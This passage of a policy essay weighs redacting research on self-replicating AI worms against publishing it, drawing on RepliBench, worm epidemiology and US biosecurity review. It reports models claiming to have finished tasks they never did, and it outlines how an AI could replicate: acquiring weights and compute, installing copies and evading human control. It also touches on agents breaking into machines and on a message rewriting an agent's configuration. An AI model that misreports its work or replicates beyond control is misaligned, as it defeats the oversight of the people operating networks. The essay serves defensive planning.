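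Papers also become training data. A model trained next year may learn a method published this year, and an attacker could then benefit from the method without having heard of the paper. AI developers can try to prevent this by removing hazardous text before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this approach on biology. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter flagged documents by keyword. In one version, a small AI classifier then checked the flagged documents in part of the training data to keep harmless ones.

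Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics without hurting their performance on unrelated tasks. The effect was also hard to reverse. The filtered models resisted further training on as many as 300 million tokens of threat-related text more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

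The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, including combinations of filtering with other safeguards, withstood an attacker who trained the model further and gave it the relevant documents. Filtering may stop a model from supplying a published method from memory, but it can't stop someone who has the paper, or a worm that looks things up as it runs, from using the method. It also requires every developer of a capable open-weight model to choose to do it. It would probably work less well for harness designs than for biology, because a harness is mostly ordinary software, and a filter strict enough to catch it would remove a lot of useful programming text.

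Better AI models can strengthen the case for withholding a detail, even though they make it easier to work out. They raise r, but they also raise n, because people who used to lack several details can get most of them from a model and may now lack only one. If, again with invented numbers, better models raise r from 0.2 to 0.7 and n from 200 to 1,000, expected harm rises from $800 million to $1.5 billion.

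### Measuring uplift

Authors can replace some of the guesswork with experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models help beginners in a laboratory. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

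Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences between the full groups was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Participants with AI still tended to get further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

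The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, so they never had to obtain materials or complete a whole project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved a lot since summer 2025.

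Researchers could use the same design to test a redaction by giving one group the redacted paper and another the full version, then comparing how far each got in rebuilding the system on an isolated network. At the 0.5% success rate in the invented example, a trial with 150 people would produce fewer than one complete success on average, so the researchers would have to track intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did. They would also need to recruit skilled programmers instead of beginners, since attackers in the Goldilocks zone have some skill, and vet anyone who would see the full paper. Both groups would need AI assistants, because real attackers have them, and the researchers would have to repeat the trial as those assistants improved.

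## What do defenders need to know?

The benefit of publishing a detail depends on which defenders would use it and for what. A legislator deciding whether to regulate open-weight models has no use for an exploit, while an engineer who writes detection software can do little with a general warning. The table lists levels of detail, roughly from least to most useful to an attacker.

| Level of detail | Who needs it | What they can do with it |
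|---|---|---|
| The threat exists | Legislators, company boards | Pay for defences and check whether current rules cover the threat |
| Capabilities it requires | AI evaluators | Test whether a model has them and follow the trend |
| Conditions, speed and scale | Network operators, emergency planners | Set deadlines for isolating machines and decide which parts of a network to separate |
| Observable traces | Network operators, makers of detection tools | Write alarms and filters, and look for machines already infected |
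| General design | Product maintainers, AI evaluators | Remove weaknesses that many products share and build tests that don't underestimate models |
| Working code | Scientists repeating the work, some detection engineers | Check the results, look for hidden functions and try out defences |

The finding that a threat exists is much more useful when published with one or two of the conditions under which it holds. For example, the worm built by Guan and colleagues runs an open-weight model on stolen computers. A legislator who knows only this can conclude that rules covering only AI companies would leave a gap.

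### From a scenario to a test

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes a scenario without including methods, but that is enough to start discussing whether anyone could stop agents that copy themselves. An evaluator then has to turn such a scenario into tasks that a model can pass or fail.

Black and colleagues did this with RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in April 2025. They adapted fault tree analysis, which starts from a bad outcome and works back through everything that would have to happen first. They concluded that a model would need to be able to obtain its own weights, obtain money or computing power, install copies on new machines, and keep those copies running without people regaining control. They divided these four capabilities into 20 groups of tasks, such as signing up for a cloud computing account or setting up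 a copy that can make further copies.

Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. If a model needs all four capabilities to replicate, failing at one is evidence that it can't, and a developer can use that evidence to argue that the model is safe to release. But AISI did not claim that a model that passed every test could replicate. To do so, the model would have to complete the steps in sequence and avoid detection. A model that succeeded at each of four steps 80% of the time would complete the whole sequence only 41% of the time, if the steps were independent.

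The scores in the 2025 paper are out of date. Its best model, given ten attempts at each task, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups, but every model failed to fool an identity check. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked 11 of those groups and found that success rates rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. The paper's overall conclusion was out of date by May 2026, when Air and colleagues' agents broke into machines and replicated from start to finish. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, still found that the gap between component tasks and realistic replication "remains substantial". Its conclusion about replication relies on RepliBench and the Fudan group's work, both from 2025, so it is probably too reassuring about break-ins. Its finding that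 no one has shown a model can keep replicating while it finds resources and evades detection is better supported.

The breakdown into capabilities has stayed useful longer than the scores because evaluators can see which of its assumptions no longer hold. For example, a model that can't pass an identity check may be unable to rent a server, but the Toronto worm ran on stolen computing power. It also didn't have to steal weights from a developer, because it used a model that anyone can download. Evaluators who know this can add tests of whether a model can break into computers, without seeing the worm's harness.

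Defenders also need to know why models fail. In AISI's tests, some models said they had finished a task without doing anything, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Someone who saw only the scores could mistake this behaviour for inability. Explaining it gives an attacker very little help. Publishing the steps that models can't do is slightly riskier, because a criminal could do them by hand, and Black and colleagues warn that human help might complete the process. But criminals already know about obstacles such as banks' identity checks.

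AISI gave different audiences different information. For its first two years, it mainly shared its test results with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then published a selection of combined results, which let the public see how fast models were improving.

### Planning for speed

Network operators need to know how long they have to respond, which researchers learned to estimate from earlier worms. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 Microsoft web servers in fourteen hours. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) described its growth with an equation long used for epidemics.

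Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and let *K* be the number of machines that one copy can infect per hour at the start, when nearly all its targets are still uninfected. As the worm spreads, more of each copy's attempts hit machines that are already infected, so its rate falls to *K*(1 − *a*). Multiplying this by the share of machines already spreading the worm gives the growth rate:

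da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

The result is an S-shaped (logistic) curve that rises exponentially at first and flattens as the worm runs out of targets. The model assumes that copies choose targets at random, that every machine is equally easy to infect, and that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the number of probes reaching one organisation's network each hour and found that *K* was about 1.8. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, *K* was only about 0.7. The code had not changed, so they inferred, without inspecting the servers, that eleven days of patching had cut the number of vulnerable servers to a little under 40% of the earlier figure. The growth curve also helped to identify the worm. An earlier version had spread slowly because of a bug, and the new curve confirmed suspicions of a second version before anyone had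 taken its code apart.

"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" concluded that future worms could spread faster than people could respond. It proposed a "Center for Disease Control" for the Internet to detect outbreaks, analyse worms and distribute countermeasures. It also described several designs for faster worms, but defenders planning a response need to know the expected speed of such a worm much more than its design.

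*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) used the same equation to calculate deadlines for defenders. It simulated a worm like Code Red to find how quickly they would have to act to keep the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines for a day, with 95% certainty. Defenders who blocked the address of each infected machine had to do so within 20 minutes of its infection. Those who instead filtered out traffic that matched a known pattern in the worm had two hours from the first infection. Both deadlines assumed that every network took part.

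The simulations also showed who should install the filters. With the two-hour deadline, filters around the customer networks in three-quarters of the Internet's component networks still let the worm infect more than 25% of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected Internet providers kept infections below 5%. The researchers needed the number of vulnerable machines, the worm's probing rate and a map of the Internet's networks for this, but they did not need the exploit.

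In September 2004, the US National Science Foundation committed $6.2 million over five years to a Center for Internet Epidemiology and Defenses (San Diego Supercomputer Center, *California Scientists Wage Joint War on Internet Plagues*, 2004). The University of California, San Diego ran it with the International Computer Science Institute, where Paxson worked. As a research centre, it met only part of the 2002 proposal, which also included on-call experts and sensors across the Internet.

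### The Slammer worm

The forecast of very fast worms came true on 25 January 2003, when the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports this figure and a count of about 75,000 infected machines, which the team considered a minimum. The same team's shorter account, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Slammer carried no destructive payload, but its traffic overloaded networks, leading to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

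Slammer was simpler than the designs in the 2002 paper. It chose addresses at random, as Code Red had, and it was fast mainly because the whole worm fitted in one small packet. A defender who had read only the paper's warning about speed would have been as well prepared as one who had studied its designs. The logistic curve fitted the outbreak very well until the worm's own traffic clogged the networks.

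Many operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved their networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. *Internet Quarantine* indicates how much faster they needed to be. In its model, a worm's speed depends on the probing rate multiplied by the number of vulnerable machines. By that measure, Slammer was close to the fastest worm for which the paper gives a deadline. In the model, filters had to stop such a worm within about two minutes. Only automatic defences could act that quickly.

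### A timetable for the Toronto worm

The same equation gives a rough timetable for an AI-driven worm. In the Toronto experiment, the worm started on one machine, which the calculation treats as one of the network's 33, and reached half the network in about five days. It is easiest to follow the ratio of infected to uninfected machines, *a*/(1 − *a*), which grows exponentially in this model. The ratio starts at 1 to 32 and reaches 1 to 1 when half the machines are infected. It has therefore grown 32-fold in five days:

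K = ln(32) / 5 ≈ 0.69 per day

Since 32 is 2 to the fifth power, the ratio doubles daily, and early in the outbreak the number of infected machines roughly does too. The model predicts that the worm will have infected 11% of the network on day two, 20% on day three and 80% on day seven. Guan and colleagues found an average of 62% on day seven, or about 20 machines instead of the predicted 26.

The prediction is too high because the model treats all machines as equally easy to infect. The worm infected the easier ones first, and its copies were then left attacking machines that had already resisted several attacks, so a single value of *K* can't describe both stages. Growth was also roughly linear at first, not exponential, which suggests that additional copies did not speed up the worm as much as the model assumes. They may have been attacking the same targets or competing for the experiment's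 limited supply of processors.

The error in the first few days matters more to a planner. If growth was linear at first and then slowed, the worm must have had at least 22% of the network by day two, twice what the logistic curve predicts. A company relying on that curve would think it had about 44 hours to isolate the worm before 10% of its machines were infected. A straight line from the first machine to the halfway point gives the company at most 18 hours.

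Planners also need to allow for bad luck. After four hours in the Code Red simulations, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of cases. *Internet Quarantine* therefore designs its defences for the 95th percentile and warns that a system built for the average outbreak would regularly fail. The Toronto runs varied too. In one that Guan and colleagues illustrate, the worm captured 27 machines.

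An operator can adapt this timetable to a different network. The test network was undefended and undivided, so a company that divides its network should have more time. If dividing it halved *K*, the halfway point in the model would move from day five to day ten. Faster processors would make it earlier. Every number in the calculation comes from the public version of the paper, so withholding the harness and the code did not prevent this kind of planning.

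A doubling time is useful even without a full growth curve. If the household-device replicator that Zhou and Freeman forecast doubled every three days (an assumed figure), one infected device would become a million in about 60 days. Governments and manufacturers would have weeks to respond if somebody noticed the outbreak early.

### Looking for traces

Operators who want to notice a worm early need to know what it does to a network. A recognisable trace can also give defenders much more time to respond. In *Internet Quarantine*, those who could filter by the worm's pattern had six times as long as those who could only block infected machines. *Internet Quarantine* also describes detecting and characterising a worm as "far easier" than understanding how it worked. Slammer was an ideal case for filtering because its traffic was easy to distinguish and used a channel that few important services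 needed.

Self-propagating AI would be harder to filter in this way. *Internet Quarantine* notes that if a worm changes its form with every copy, filtering by pattern works no better than blocking machines one at a time. A worm that writes a new attack for each target comes close to changing form with every copy. Detection tools would have to rely more on its behaviour. For example, Guan and colleagues observed repeated use of the same stolen passwords across many machines, though a stealthier worm might not do this.

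Attackers can use published traces too. Staniford and colleagues worried that an attacker who followed the public analysis of an outbreak might learn how to improve the worm, but they also saw that open analysis would let more people help. They expected their proposed centre to be "partially open", publishing some information and checking what went in and out. They also wanted its sensors to be varied or secret enough that nobody could design a worm to avoid them. For AI-driven worms, this suggests publishing the traces operators should look for, but not exactly how a particular product detects them.

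### Who needs the design?

Product maintainers can often fix a weakness from a general description. The makers of agent programs can learn from AgentWorm that an incoming message should not be able to rewrite an agent's configuration, without seeing the wording of the message that did it. When a flaw is specific to one product, its maintainer needs exact details but can receive them before anyone else. Microsoft had a patch ready before the public learned of the flaw that Slammer later used.

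AI evaluators have a stronger reason to see the harness design. If Guan and colleagues are right that simple harnesses have led evaluators to underestimate small models, evaluators need a harness about as good as the one the team withheld. This is a serious drawback of the redaction, since a poor test could lead a developer to release a dangerous open-weight model that nobody can recall. But relatively few organisations run such tests, so a team could share the harness with them without publishing it.

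Publishing a general design may also reveal more than it used to. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited public information. Some developers withhold parts of these tools to prevent misuse, and AISI expects agents to get better at rebuilding the tools. If agents also get better at rebuilding worms, authors should treat a detailed description of a harness as almost as sensitive as its code.

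### When a description is not enough

Some defenders do need a working sample, as research on Code Red, Nimda and Slammer shows. Researchers who took Slammer apart found mistakes in how it generated random addresses. Each copy could reach only part of the Internet, so many copies would never probe the networks that researchers were monitoring. Because they had studied the code, the researchers knew that their count of infected machines was a minimum and that they could still estimate the worm's overall probing rate. From the traffic alone, they might have assumed the count was complete.

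Watching a worm spread also reveals little about what else it can do. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July because its author had programmed it to, and it could start again the next month. Nobody could have predicted this from the growth curve. Nimda, another 2001 worm, was even less well understood. Staniford and colleagues wrote that people knew how it spread but not what it might do if it received the right trigger. They wanted their proposed centre to have specialist tools and a laboratory of virtual machines for examining such code.

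This evidence supports giving samples to specialists, but it gives weaker support for publishing a worm built in a laboratory. Code Red, Nimda and Slammer were already on many thousands of machines, so anyone who wanted a copy could get one. Sharing a sample added little danger and helped researchers answer urgent questions. The builders of a laboratory worm may control every copy, and they already know what it was designed to do.

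Slammer also shows the risk of releasing working code. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (Weaver, Staniford and colleagues) reports that the worm's author borrowed code from a published exploit. Microsoft's patch had been available for about six months when the worm appeared, but at least 75,000 machines were still vulnerable. The exploit's publishers could reasonably have pointed to the patch, but delaying publication had not made their code harmless.

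Detection engineers could learn from the Toronto worm what they can't learn from the paper, such as how it would react to a new alarm or a blocked connection. Because the worm adapts, a recording of one outbreak won't show this, and an engineer would have to run the worm against the defence on an isolated network. Scientists repeating the work also need the code, to check whether the reported success rates depend on some undisclosed feature of the harness. Both groups have a good case for access, but neither needs the code to be public.

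## How is risky biology research reviewed before publication?

The Toronto team found no established process for deciding what to publish about an AI worm, so it improvised one. Biologists who work with dangerous pathogens have had formal rules for more than a decade. In the United States, review begins when a researcher applies for a grant. If the project looks risky, the researcher, the university and the funder agree in advance on safety measures and how to communicate the results. The government replaced its main policy in July 2026 and was still setting up the new system that autumn.

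### From the Fink report to the 2024 policy

Under a 1985 Reagan administration directive, American scientists can publish fundamental research freely unless the government classifies it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that the directive has no option between free publication and classification. The government can't require a redacted version unless it invokes export controls, and it is impractical to classify work that a university has already done in an open laboratory.

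In 2003, a group of journal editors set out their own principles. They wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, but accepted that someone might misuse the information. According to *Dual dual-use research of concern*, their position was that an editor should consider changing or refusing a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits.

No national body then had the job of reviewing proposed experiments for this danger. A US National Research Council committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink described "experiments of concern" and recommended ways to review them in its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). The government followed one of the committee's recommendations in early 2004 by forming the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. This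 panel of experts advises the government and can recommend changes to a paper, but it can't stop a journal from printing it.

The NSABB helped to define "dual-use research of concern", a term later policies adopted. It means life sciences research whose results someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A 2012 policy covered such research when the US government funded or conducted it, and a 2014 policy covered oversight by universities and other institutions, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a summary from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. In 2017, the government added guidance on how its departments should review work on enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

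The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined all three and covered more pathogens. Neither this policy nor its successor gives the NSABB a role in reviewing individual projects.

### The steps of a review

The 2024 policy has since lapsed, but it describes the process in more detail than its successor. It divides risky projects into two categories.

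Category 1 is mainly about misuse of the results. A project belongs there if it uses a listed pathogen or toxin, experts would expect one of nine outcomes, and reviewers conclude that the project meets the definition of dual-use research of concern. The outcomes include making a pathogen more contagious or harder to detect. Experts need not be confident that an outcome will occur, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. Category 2 covers work that might create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, whether or not the original pathogen is on a list.

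A review has six steps:

1. The researcher compares the planned work with the lists and tells the funder in the grant application if it may qualify.
2. The funder judges the scientific merit first. If it is considering paying for the project, it notifies the institution.
3. The institution's review body, which has at least five members, decides whether the project belongs in either category and reports to the funder within 30 days. The funder checks the decision.
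4. The review body and the researcher weigh the risks against the benefits and draft a risk mitigation plan, which is due within 90 days of the decision.
5. The funder decides whether the benefits justify the risks, if possible within another 90 days. For Category 2, a panel at the level of the government department advises it first.
6. The researcher follows the approved plan and reports on progress every year, or every six months for Category 2. If an ordinary project unexpectedly becomes risky, the researcher has to stop and start the review from the beginning.

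The fourth and fifth steps alone can take 180 days. An institution can use its existing biosafety committee as the review body if it adds the right expertise, or it can pay an outside one. Members with a stake in a project must step aside, and researchers can appeal a decision.

*Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) lists questions for the review body. Members consider who would have access to the results, whether similar findings are already public and in how much detail, and whether the project gathers scattered facts in a way that exposes a weakness. They also consider how easily someone could use the information to do harm, and whether vaccines or drugs could limit the damage.

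Some of these questions resemble the test of marginal uplift. For example, a committee that asks whether a result is already public is partly estimating *r*, the chance that an attacker would get it anyway. But the guidance allows answers such as "highly likely" or "with great difficulty" instead of numbers, so two committees could reach different verdicts on the same project without being able to say exactly where they disagree. To address this, the guidance recommends that people with different backgrounds debate the case and challenge one another's assumptions.

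### A publication plan before the results

The risk mitigation plan also covers communication. The review body and the researcher can decide what the researcher will disclose, when, where and how widely, and they can plan a redacted version. They may also decide that the paper should mention any effective treatments. The researcher must follow any communication measures in the approved plan. For Category 2 projects, the department's panel must also expect the researcher to communicate the results responsibly.

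The guidance describes redaction as voluntary, which fits the 1985 directive. But a funder that finds a plan inadequate can ask for redaction, refuse the grant or end it. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose current funding and the chance of future grants, and so can other life scientists at the same institution. This gives the funder a lot of influence, most of it before the project starts, when nobody has spent years on the work or promised a journal a manuscript and the researcher can still change the experiment. The policy requires the Category 2 panel to check that no safer method would answer the question equally well.

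Planning this early is difficult because experiments produce surprises, so the 2024 policy calls for researchers to keep reassessing their work. Even so, many concerns come to light only when scientists write up their findings, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*. This would be less of a problem for people building an AI worm. They know from the beginning that their code will be dangerous, even if they can't predict how far it will spread, so they could agree on how to handle it before writing it.

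### What is in force in late 2026?

President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful or contagious, with potentially serious consequences for society. It also gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

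The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most of the research that the 2024 policy covered, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. On 7 May, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's instructions for applying the policy. NIH therefore never properly tested the new detailed process. The replacement was due in early September 2025 but came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

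The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. A project that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still be funded, but the researcher must declare the possibility in writing and the institution's review body must assess the risks and benefits. A single federal review body then advises the funder on whether the ban applies. A researcher who makes a false declaration can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

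The new policy has few rules about publication. It counts an information hazard as a possible harm to society, and the required safeguards can include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript. But authors have to describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal asks, and the policy suggests, but doesn't require, that editors consider stricter review. The 2024 plan was a way to carry out risky research and report it responsibly, but the 2026 plan has to ensure that the dangerous research doesn't happen. The government has shifted most of its effort from overseeing how scientists publish to deciding which research to fund.

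Officials had until 18 October to set up the federal review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days for guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review bodies. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the agency has flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold until it sets its own requirements. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still said this in September, and the agency does not appear to have published the requirements by the end of November. A biologist with a flagged project therefore has to suspend it and does not yet have a working way to get it through review.

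NIH is separately revising the rules for biosafety committees, which check laboratory safety rather than publication plans. The committees currently oversee work with engineered genetic material at institutions that receive NIH support. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a draft that would extend their oversight to all biohazards, including natural pathogens that cause human disease. Institutions would publish a current list of committee members on their websites instead of sending NIH a yearly one. The comment period closed on 19 October.

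### Checks by other funders and the WHO

In 2005, Britain's main biomedical funders, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, adopted procedures for reviewing grant applications that might lead to misuse, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* They could do this on their own authority. The first two are public bodies and Wellcome is a private charity, so the reviews included some privately funded research, which American rules have had difficulty covering. Like the American system, the British one doesn't cover scientists who don't need the funding.

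The World Health Organization's *Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* (2022) gives governments, institutions, funders and publishers voluntary advice on biosafety, laboratory security and dual-use research. It may help a country design its own review system, but the WHO has no power to approve experiments and does not penalize laboratories in countries that ignore the framework.

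### How well does review work?

The evidence is limited, and much of it concerns journals. David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed 400 randomly chosen life sciences journals and received 155 replies. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 7.7% of the journals that replied (about 12) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and only 5.8% (about nine) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years.

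These figures are about 15 years old, and more than 60% of the journals didn't reply. The reported number of journals that had handled such papers may also be too low. One editor had reviewed manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term, and another appeared to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, still found written policies at only a minority of life sciences journals.

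Journals have seldom refused a paper on these grounds, although such refusals were envisaged in 2003. In the best-known disputes, including those over bird flu, editors and outside reviewers ultimately supported publication. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* found that editors almost always chose to publish such papers in full. They usually asked for more information about safety measures, which tended to make the papers longer, and often added an editorial on the scientific value of the work. Publishing in full may have been right in each case, because the system gave editors no practical way to impose a redaction.

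Scientists can also publish without a journal by posting papers on preprint servers before peer review, so a journal may find a dangerous detail only after it is online. *Preprinting Microbiology* warned that these servers needed screening like that of traditional journals.

Even less is known about institutional review. A low number of flagged projects could mean that little research is dangerous, or that researchers fail to recognise the danger. Finding out which requires checking the unflagged projects. The 2024 policy allowed officials to re-examine some studies that funders had considered for Category 2, but this would have missed projects that nobody thought to declare. The 2026 policy is better here because the federal review body may audit up to 25% of negative declarations each year. If it publishes the error rate, that could be the most useful evidence yet on whether scientists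 can judge the risks of their own work.

There is better evidence that vague rules catch the wrong projects. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, US agencies had suspended 40 projects as potentially dangerous since 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had explicitly excluded the tuberculosis bacterium from its Category 1 list, but the executive order used no such list.

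The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, said the new policy could be both too lax and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general. Gronvall's claim about its purpose is hard to test, but Lipsitch's worry is already plausible because many of the suspended projects concerned a disease that the previous list had excluded.

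### Which levers exist for AI?

Governments have several ways to make a biologist accept review. Most of them are weaker for research on self-propagating AI.

| Lever | In US biology | For self-propagating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of risky work | Lists of pathogens and, in all recent policies, lists of dangerous outcomes | No agreed list, though tests such as RepliBench define relevant capabilities |
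| Research money | Conditions on federal grants | Can reach university teams with public grants, but not companies that fund themselves |
| Materials | Legal controls on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins | Open-weight models and ordinary computers |
| Local committees | Biosafety committees already in place at many institutions | Few established equivalents |
| Journals | Some editors screen papers | Teams often post results online before peer review, or never submit them to a journal |

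Review of biology research is enforced mainly through conditions on funding, which don't bind every institution. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal life sciences funding to check all their life sciences research, whoever pays for it. It can only encourage other institutions to do the same and warn that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. The 2025 executive order called for a strategy on privately funded research and, where officials lacked authority, a proposal for new laws. According to the new policy, issued more than a year later, stopping all such research would still need legislation. An AI company with no research grants is in much the same position as a privately funded laboratory. The threat of losing contracts might have more influence, since some AI companies sell to governments.

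Grant conditions could work for some academic teams. For example, the defence-linked programme that helped fund the Toronto worm could have required an agreed publication plan. Such a condition would not have affected Anthropic, which funded its own study of television boxes.

The need for physical materials is an even more important difference between biology and software. The 2026 policy doesn't ban purely computational research, even to design new forms of pathogens, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies again if someone proposes to make the organism in a laboratory, so officials have a second chance to intervene. They would have no such chance once a team has written a worm that works on a test network, because an attacker who obtains the code doesn't need a laboratory or a supplier of dangerous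 materials. Reviewers of AI research would therefore have to do most of their work before the code leaves the team, and preferably before anyone writes it.

They would also need a clear idea of what to look for. Biology's lists of outcomes would be easier to adapt to AI than its lists of pathogens. A university could require review of any project that intends to build software that breaks into other machines, copies its own model onto them and runs it there. Adding the ability to hide from defenders could trigger a stricter review, as enhancing a pandemic pathogen did under the 2024 policy. The tuberculosis cases show the risk of making the rule much broader. A rule covering all software that "could spread" would include ordinary update tools and much harmless security research.

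Reviews of AI research would have to be faster than reviews of biology research. An American biology review could take six months after an institution flagged a project, and Palisade's tests showed that AI models can become much better at copying themselves in nine months. A plan written at the start of such a review might be out of date before the funder approved it. The 2026 policy provides for urgent reviews within 30 days, but only for emergencies and national security. An AI committee would probably need to review routine cases almost that quickly, and would probably have to review the plan again when a much stronger model appeared.

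Some of this could start without a law. Wellcome's example suggests that a private foundation can choose to check applications for risk of misuse, and foundations that fund AI safety research could do the same. They could ask applicants to state, before building anything, which parts they expect to publish and who would approve a change to that plan.

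## Did redaction work in biology?

Biologists have argued about redaction more often than they have tried it. Only one of the six publications discussed below left out a detail thought to be dangerous, and that detail proved less dangerous than its discoverers had feared. The other five appeared with their methods or reasoning intact, two of them after US officials had tried to stop full publication.

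To succeed, a redaction must keep the detail secret, still get it to the people who need it, let other scientists check the work, and plausibly prevent some harm. These four tests are also useful for papers published in full, because they show what a redaction might have gained or lost.

### Bird flu in ferrets

According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, H5N1 bird flu killed more than half of the few people who caught it but did not spread from person to person. Some respected virologists doubted that it could ever spread through the air between mammals. In 2011 two teams showed that it could, at least between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison both altered the virus with well-known laboratory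 techniques, and Kawaoka worked with less virulent strains. The US government funded both projects.

Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta that September. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The idea was therefore public, in alarming terms, before anyone had decided what to do about the methods.

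The NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board, reviewed the manuscripts that the teams had sent to *Science* and *Nature*. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board unanimously recommended in December 2011 that neither be published in full. It wanted the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but NIH agreed and both journals held the papers back.

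NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons for this advice. The finding was valuable because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, but the details would let others make such a strain. A redacted paper could warn people about the risk without explaining how to make the strain. The Toronto team later tried to do the same with its worm.

Fouchier replied that the people monitoring flu in affected countries needed the instructions too, or at least the list of mutations. If they found those mutations in the field, they could stamp out an outbreak before it became a pandemic. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Fouchier also argued that terrorists had much easier ways to do harm. That second argument does not address the board's lesser worry that other laboratories might repeat the work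 and accidentally let the virus escape.

The two sides were closer than they seemed, since the board's first plan would have given selected scientists the full details, as National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* describes. Bruce Alberts, then the editor of *Science*, wanted a written plan for this before agreeing to a redaction. But no system for sharing the details existed, and the government did not produce one in the three months before the planned publication date. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, including those in countries where the virus was common, and find a way to stop recipients from passing the methods on. In March the board was still calling for a workable mechanism, and it noted that many of the obstacles were legal. More than a decade later, in 2025, a protein-design paper was published with tiered access.

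In February 2012 the WHO held a meeting in Geneva, mostly of flu researchers and health officials. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified what their experiments had shown. The group concluded that delaying both papers and printing them in full was better than printing redacted versions quickly. Flu researchers had agreed in January to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

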